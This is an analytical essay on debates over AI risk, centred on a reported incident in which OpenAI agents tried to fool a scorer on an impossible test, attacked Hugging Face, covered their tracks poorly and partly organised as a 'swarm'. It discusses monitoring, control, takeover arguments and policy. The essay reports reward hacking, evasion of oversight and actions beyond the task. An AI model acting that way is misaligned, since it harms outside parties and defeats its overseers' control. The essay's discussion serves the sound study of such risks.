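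OpenAI's findings support much of this. It reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitoring works, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to help its monitors recognise such behaviour. The hundredfold improvement from ChatGPT's usual setup looks like control, but some of it may depend on alignment. Part of that setup is written instructions, which don't physically prevent an agent from doing anything and work only if training has produced a model that tends to obey them.

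They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify particular dangers and prepare for each. Cyberattacks are urgent because agents can carry them out from start to finish without people. Pathogens and military AI need their own defences. This approach usefully corrects the idea that an escaped agent can do anything. Preparing for particular dangers works less well if a capable agent finds one that nobody has listed, as OpenAI's agents did when they turned a software service into a message board.

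The essay is unusually frank about its authors' mistakes. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, before the public uses it, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be, and so did not expect such fast progress in areas like hacking. The first two admissions considerably weaken their earlier case. They had argued that the many steps between invention and use give people many chances to intervene, and that firms have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, but the harm in July came from a model that OpenAI had never sold.

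They nevertheless think the incident supports their "continuity hypothesis" that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while AI is still too weak to do very serious harm. Everyone learned about the rogue agents while they were still covering their tracks poorly, and the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. This describes what happened well, but the agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have been much more careful if they had tried to hide from people. The tracks they left therefore don't necessarily show that they were bad at hiding.

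Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that if companies and governments invest enough in control, it can keep up with capability. On their view, later incidents should also be discovered early and do limited harm, at least at companies that follow their advice. Finding that agents had hidden inside a well-defended company for months would be strong evidence against their view, while a series of small, quickly detected incidents would be evidence against Cotra's.

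### Whether the agents went rogue

In the Noema magazine essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), the philosopher Ken Archer and the Oxford student Nobel Suhendra deny that the incident involved rogue AI. Noema's editor, Gardels, had written in July that OpenAI's model "went rogue by its own reasoning" (*AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*).

Archer and Suhendra think the usual idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it imagines a machine with general intelligence that follows an instruction to absurd lengths. A chess program can do this because the rules of chess fix its goal and every position it can meet. But they argue that general intelligence includes the ability to step back when a plan isn't working and ask whether it still makes sense. In their view, language models can't step back like this because they are "plot extenders", which continue whatever story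 their context has begun. Archer and Suhendra therefore think OpenAI's agents kept trying to pass an impossible test because their intelligence was limited, not because they had a will of their own.

Parts of the essay's account fit the incident well. A person who had spent days trying to fool a scorer might have asked whether the scorer existed. The agents also began to call themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and a system that continues stories might well follow that one wherever it led. But the account does a poor job of explaining why some agents read the same messages as the others, decided that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Archer and Suhendra could reply that those agents were continuing a different story, about a conscientious machine. If the theory can explain both joining and refusing in this way, though, it can't predict which an agent will do.

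The supposed contradiction also depends on how Archer and Suhendra define general intelligence. The system described in takeover arguments is very good at planning, persuasion and research, and under the orthogonality thesis it need not question its final goal. Even if Archer and Suhendra would not call that system generally intelligent, it could still do everything those arguments describe. Also, some people who were clearly able to reflect on their plans have thought about terrible ones and still carried them out.

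Much of the dispute is about the word "rogue". The agents went rogue in ABC News's sense of acting beyond their task. Whether they had a will of their own is a separate question, and the answer would not change what happened to Hugging Face. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rightly distinguishes volition from harm. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but says that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

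The Noema essay implies a prediction that researchers could test. If language models can't question their own plans, training them to stop at impossible tasks should work mainly on tasks that resemble the training examples. On unfamiliar kinds of impossible tasks, they should go back to trying anything that might succeed. If OpenAI's newer models reliably stop and ask for help in situations their training didn't cover, then either they can question their plans after all, or a plot extender can be safe without that ability.

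## What the choice of framing does to public attention and policy

A government that sees the July attack as a step towards a takeover will spend its time and money differently from one that sees it as bad security. Critics of takeover arguments have complained for years that talk of extinction wastes both. In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The present risks such critics have in mind are usually harms like misinformation, loss of privacy and biased decisions. If they are right, a regulator might spend a year looking for a scheming lending program while an ordinary one turned people down because of faulty data.

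### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the complaint as an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
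2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise of the argument that such talk distracts from present harm, though the conclusion does follow from them. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and caused the fear. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also dominated policy debates, but usually by playing down the dangers.

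The comparison with tobacco may help the critics, because a cigarette company gains nothing by announcing that its product could kill everyone, while a warning about AI also advertises how powerful AI is. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats talk of AGI partly as marketing, and cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

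Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that politicians have neglected present harms. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic harm from the largest models. One of the colleagues, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so readers may want to look for counterexamples. But even a complete list of bills wouldn't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

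Suppose a parliamentary committee spends ten days a year on AI, all of them on present harms. Talk of extinction then makes AI more prominent, so the committee spends 16 days on it, half of them on extinction. Present harms now get eight days, two fewer than before. If the total had risen to 24 days, split the same way, present harms would have got 12. Their share of the time halves in both cases, but they get fewer days only when the total is 16.

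Swoboda and colleagues accept that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, removing biased material from training data may help people whom a model would otherwise treat unfairly, but it might do little to prevent a takeover.

### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they differed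 in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, possibly chance |
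| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, possibly chance | +0.07, possibly chance |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, possibly chance |

The −0.42 effect is the only result that supports the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect, so they applied a stricter test. The −0.42 effect narrowly missed significance on that test and did not reappear in Study 3. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause immediate harm.

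Oddly, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate ones, although an existential catastrophe would be far worse than a biased hiring program. Most answers may already have been near the top of the scale, or people may have found it hard to take the question literally. Either would make the impact ratings less informative than the other ratings.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. But they can't show what years of such headlines do, and they didn't test legislators, editors or charitable foundations. Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers, since they could rate two equally high, whereas a foundation can't spend the same grant on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise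 concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

The experiments also compared only two kinds of danger, familiar present harms and AI that escapes control. The bank with the obedient lender is neither, so the results don't show whether headlines about either danger make people less interested in a gradual loss of influence.

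Campaigners have the more practical worry that warnings of extinction may not move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, say that such warnings have not produced sustained public pressure. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in the story. In their test on 1,063 people, messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and advocacy organisations, so they know the problem well but also have methods to promote. If they are right, a campaigner who fears a takeover might win more support by talking about jobs, but the resulting laws might protect jobs and do nothing to prevent a takeover.

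### Killer robots

Science fiction could influence opinion even if news headlines don't. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in 2018 with autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human deciding. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents say the phrase frightens people with images from films.

Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots", as they describe on the political science site Good Authority. They also asked everyone which films and television series they had seen from a list of popular ones. Half the sample answered this question before the ones about weapons, so that they would already have science fiction in mind.

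Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions significantly affected answers across the whole sample. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the keenest viewers alone were even more opposed if they had just answered the question about films. This pattern may not show that films change minds, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about machines turning on their owners.

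Framing can still affect opinion about autonomous weapons. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. A claim of necessity gives people a reason to change their minds, while a frightening name may not.

The survey also leaves out the officials who buy the weapons, and a few of them may influence weapons policy more than millions of filmgoers do. Reynolds (2023) describes how General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum". He wondered how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. The film may have shaped his thinking or just given him a convenient name for a worry he already had, and a survey of the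 public can't show which.

### Whether extinction stories have shaped policy

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in AI and Ethics that these stories have already influenced governments. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning from that year's extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the groups that wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests, created an oversight board and made large developers legally liable for some harms.

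These examples show that people who worry about extinction have access to politicians. They are weaker evidence that governments neglected other harms as a result. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the act's list of high-risk uses includes software for assessing people's creditworthiness. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

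Another example from Bareis and colleagues counts against their argument. They credit ties between Vice President JD Vance and investors including Marc Andreessen with moving existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of the idea that AI could kill everyone, and the administration Vance serves in has resisted calls to slow AI down.

Their review of the academic literature is more persuasive. In September 2024 they searched two large databases for papers on AI and existential risk, found 233 results, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit. At least two of the three read each paper. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, ownership or politics that AI depends on, and many treated AI as an agent that simply becomes more capable. These omissions are serious because a superintelligence would need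 electricity and somebody would own the company that built it. But the search took place four months before Kulveit and colleagues first circulated their argument, which is largely about economics and politics. It also excluded work outside the two databases, where much of the debate takes place.

Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI fits into society now. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, similarly argues that talk of extinction diverts attention from the concentration of economic and computing power. But some people who fear catastrophe also worry about that concentration, because a coup with loyal AI would depend on it.

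According to Georgia Tech, Milton Mueller, a professor there who has studied information technology policy for four decades, argues that an all-powerful AI isn't a real prospect and that governments should regulate each use of AI separately. In his view, copyright law can deal with companies that copy text to train models, and the Food and Drug Administration can supervise AI in medicine. His example of misalignment is a boat-racing game in which an AI scored more points by circling the course than it would have by winning. He sees this as a fault in the scoring, which programmers can correct.

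Regulation by sector suits the obedient lender quite well, because banks already have a regulator who could require human loan officers. It is a poor fit for the July attack, because the agents were taking a test inside the company that made them, where no industry regulator would normally have been watching. Programmers could correct the scoring afterwards, as Mueller says, but by then Hugging Face had lost private data.

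### The opposite mistake

Calling extinction risk "science fiction" can make people worry about it too little, even if stories about extinction can also make them worry too much. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, argues that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so it would be strange to dismiss the risk because it resembles the plot of a film.

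This principle is right, but it is useful only if there is some reason to believe the probability. Anyone can invent a disaster and give it a chance of one in a thousand, and for AI the numbers are mostly guesses. The principle supports spending money to find out whether the danger is real, as astronomers did with the asteroid YR4. It gives much less support to expensive restrictions that make sense only if the guess is correct.

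The "sci-fi" label appears even in work that defends talk of extinction. When Hoes announced her results online, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts her finding but objects strongly to the phrase. Her experiments didn't test whether such phrases make people dismiss a real danger. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same six premises for a takeover, telling only one group that critics call the argument science fiction, and checking whether that group finds any of the premises less believable. The weak effect of "killer robots" gives some reason to expect little difference among the general public.

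Experts may be more sensitive to labels, because they have reputations to protect. A vivid story can also attract them for poor reasons. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence had "wonderful stories" that made the subject easy to talk about, but that this didn't show where the greatest risk lay.

### Three kinds of remedy

People who fear a takeover tend to favour limits on who can develop or use the most capable AI. People who expect institutions to absorb AI usually prefer resilience, such as better computer security and backup systems. People who fear gradual disempowerment want to protect human influence, for example with rights of appeal or laws that reserve certain decisions for people.

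| Remedy | Bank with the scheming lender | Bank with the obedient lender | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on development and access | Fewer systems are able to scheme | Little changes, because a modest system is enough | A few companies or officials control the best AI |
| Resilience | Daily caps and other lenders limit the damage | Helps if some of the other lenders still employ people | A bank with good backups may feel safe relying on AI |
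| Protection of human influence | Staff can notice problems and take over | Staff keep the skill of lending | Credit costs more, and people have biases too |

The remedies conflict most clearly over open models, which anyone can download and run. Once a company has released a model, it can't take it back or switch off the copies, which is a strong objection for anyone who wants to limit access. But open models also have advantages for resilience. A small hospital can use one to look for weaknesses in its computers before a criminal does, and independent researchers can study how the models work. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in their original essay that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

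Open models could protect human influence or weaken it. A town whose bank refuses it credit could run its own model to check the bank's reasoning, without permission from the company that supplied the bank's model. But free models also make it cheaper for every other bank to replace its loan officers.

Suppose only five companies may run the most capable AI. A regulator can inspect all five, but someone planning a coup needs the loyalty of only one or two. If 5,000 organisations may run it, no single group has a decisive advantage, but the regulator can't watch them all and a misaligned system has far more places to hide. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greater danger will prefer five, while someone who fears a coup more may well prefer 5,000. Those who fear both could accept five and insist that courts, legislators and outside inspectors can see what the companies are doing.

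Such openness may help other developers go faster. Anthropic gave this reason when it removed evidence from METR's report in November, and it would be a good reason for secrecy if the main danger were a race. But a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would say the same thing. One partial solution is to let inspectors who don't work for any developer see everything and publish their conclusions without the technical details.

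### What rivals agreed on

In November 2025, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published an article with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The article grew out of a workshop that July, where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

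Much of the agreement is conditional. The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal. They also agree that AI will probably do very well on most existing tests within a few years, and that at the end of 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably.

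Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can produce strong AGI alone, because a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as the years by which they thought strong AGI had an even chance of arriving. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

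Both sides say that alignment is unsolved and that developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They still disagree about whether other methods of control would be enough once AI is much more capable than people.

Their shared policies include:

- keeping current AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions
- independent audits during and after training, and protection for whistleblowers
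- governments with enough technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing
- a watch for any attempt to make AI improve itself rapidly in secret

These proposals are useful because people can adopt them without settling the larger argument. But the July attack exposed a gap in one of them, the rule about what people may hand over to AI. Nobody at OpenAI decided to let agents control a research cluster, so that rule would not have prevented the attack without good security.

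The agreement also leaves out one of the main parties to the debate. The joint article says that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because it brings benefits and helps people learn about the risks. Kulveit and colleagues could agree about the benefits, but they argue that this spread is how people lose their influence. They would probably be happier with the proposal to keep AI out of government decisions. Two groups that disagree about superintelligence can therefore agree on points that someone who fears the obedient lender would partly reject.

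The two sides now agree on less than they did in 2025, when everyone involved thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Kokotajlo's group expected that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. One reader had asked in the comments about an intermediate case, in which AI did 60–70% of research tasks and people supplied the new ideas. METR found something similar at Anthropic, where progress had nearly doubled in speed. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that people still direct the work, and the other side can reply that an acceleration would begin with a doubling like this. In the joint article, both sides promised measures that would distinguish the two futures, and those measures need to cover cases of this sort.

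### California's laws of September 2026

California passed laws on both kinds of danger in September 2026. One covers auditing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and another bans firing decisions made by AI alone. Newsom had previously vetoed SB 1047, which covered frontier AI, and, in October 2025, a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people.

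The two laws count against the strongest form of the distraction argument, since the same legislators passed both. They also conflict with each other far less than policies on open models do, because auditing a developer's tests doesn't make it harder for a warehouse worker to keep her job.

Neither law would fully address the case of the bank with the obedient lender. That bank never fired its loan officers, but it stopped replacing them when they retired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern among young workers. A ban on automated firing protects people from unfair treatment, but an institution can still lose all its human skill without firing anyone.

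The rule's effect also depends heavily on what "alone" means in practice. A manager who approves 60 recommended dismissals without reading them has made each decision only formally. The rule would protect workers better if the manager had to record her own reason for each dismissal and the worker could challenge it before someone else.

Audits face a different problem, because the scheming lender is best at deceiving auditors. An audit can still catch careless security, missing records and systems that hide their aims badly. How much more it can achieve depends on who chooses the questions and what the auditor may publish. Both limited METR's investigation of the July attack.

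### Calls to slow down

The best-known request to slow AI development used to be the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. It asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, but the leading companies did not pause. The calls to slow down in September 2026 were different because Anthropic's chief executive made one of them, and several of his largest competitors supported him.

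By November, calls for a slowdown had changed what companies said more than how fast they moved. Anthropic was still speeding up, and OpenAI had paused some of its training because of its own agents' behaviour, not under an agreement with its rivals. Supporters of a slowdown want others to join in because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. But an agreement among the leading companies could also protect them from new competitors, and critics of their warnings have suspected them of wanting that since 2023.

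A slowdown at the leading companies would reduce some dangers more than others. Suppose inspectors need six years to learn how to test a new kind of AI, and developers are four years from building it. If development runs at half speed, the AI arrives in eight years and the inspectors are ready. But the obedient lender requires no new AI, so banks could keep replacing loan officers with the models they already have. Protecting loan officers would require limits on how banks use AI, which would do little to slow research at OpenAI or Anthropic.

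Companies that call for a slowdown can show they mean it by supporting limits that outsiders enforce and that would require them to give something up. A leading company gives up little by proposing that everyone stop where they are. It would give up more by accepting a cap on its own computing power, or by letting inspectors halt a training run it wanted to finish.
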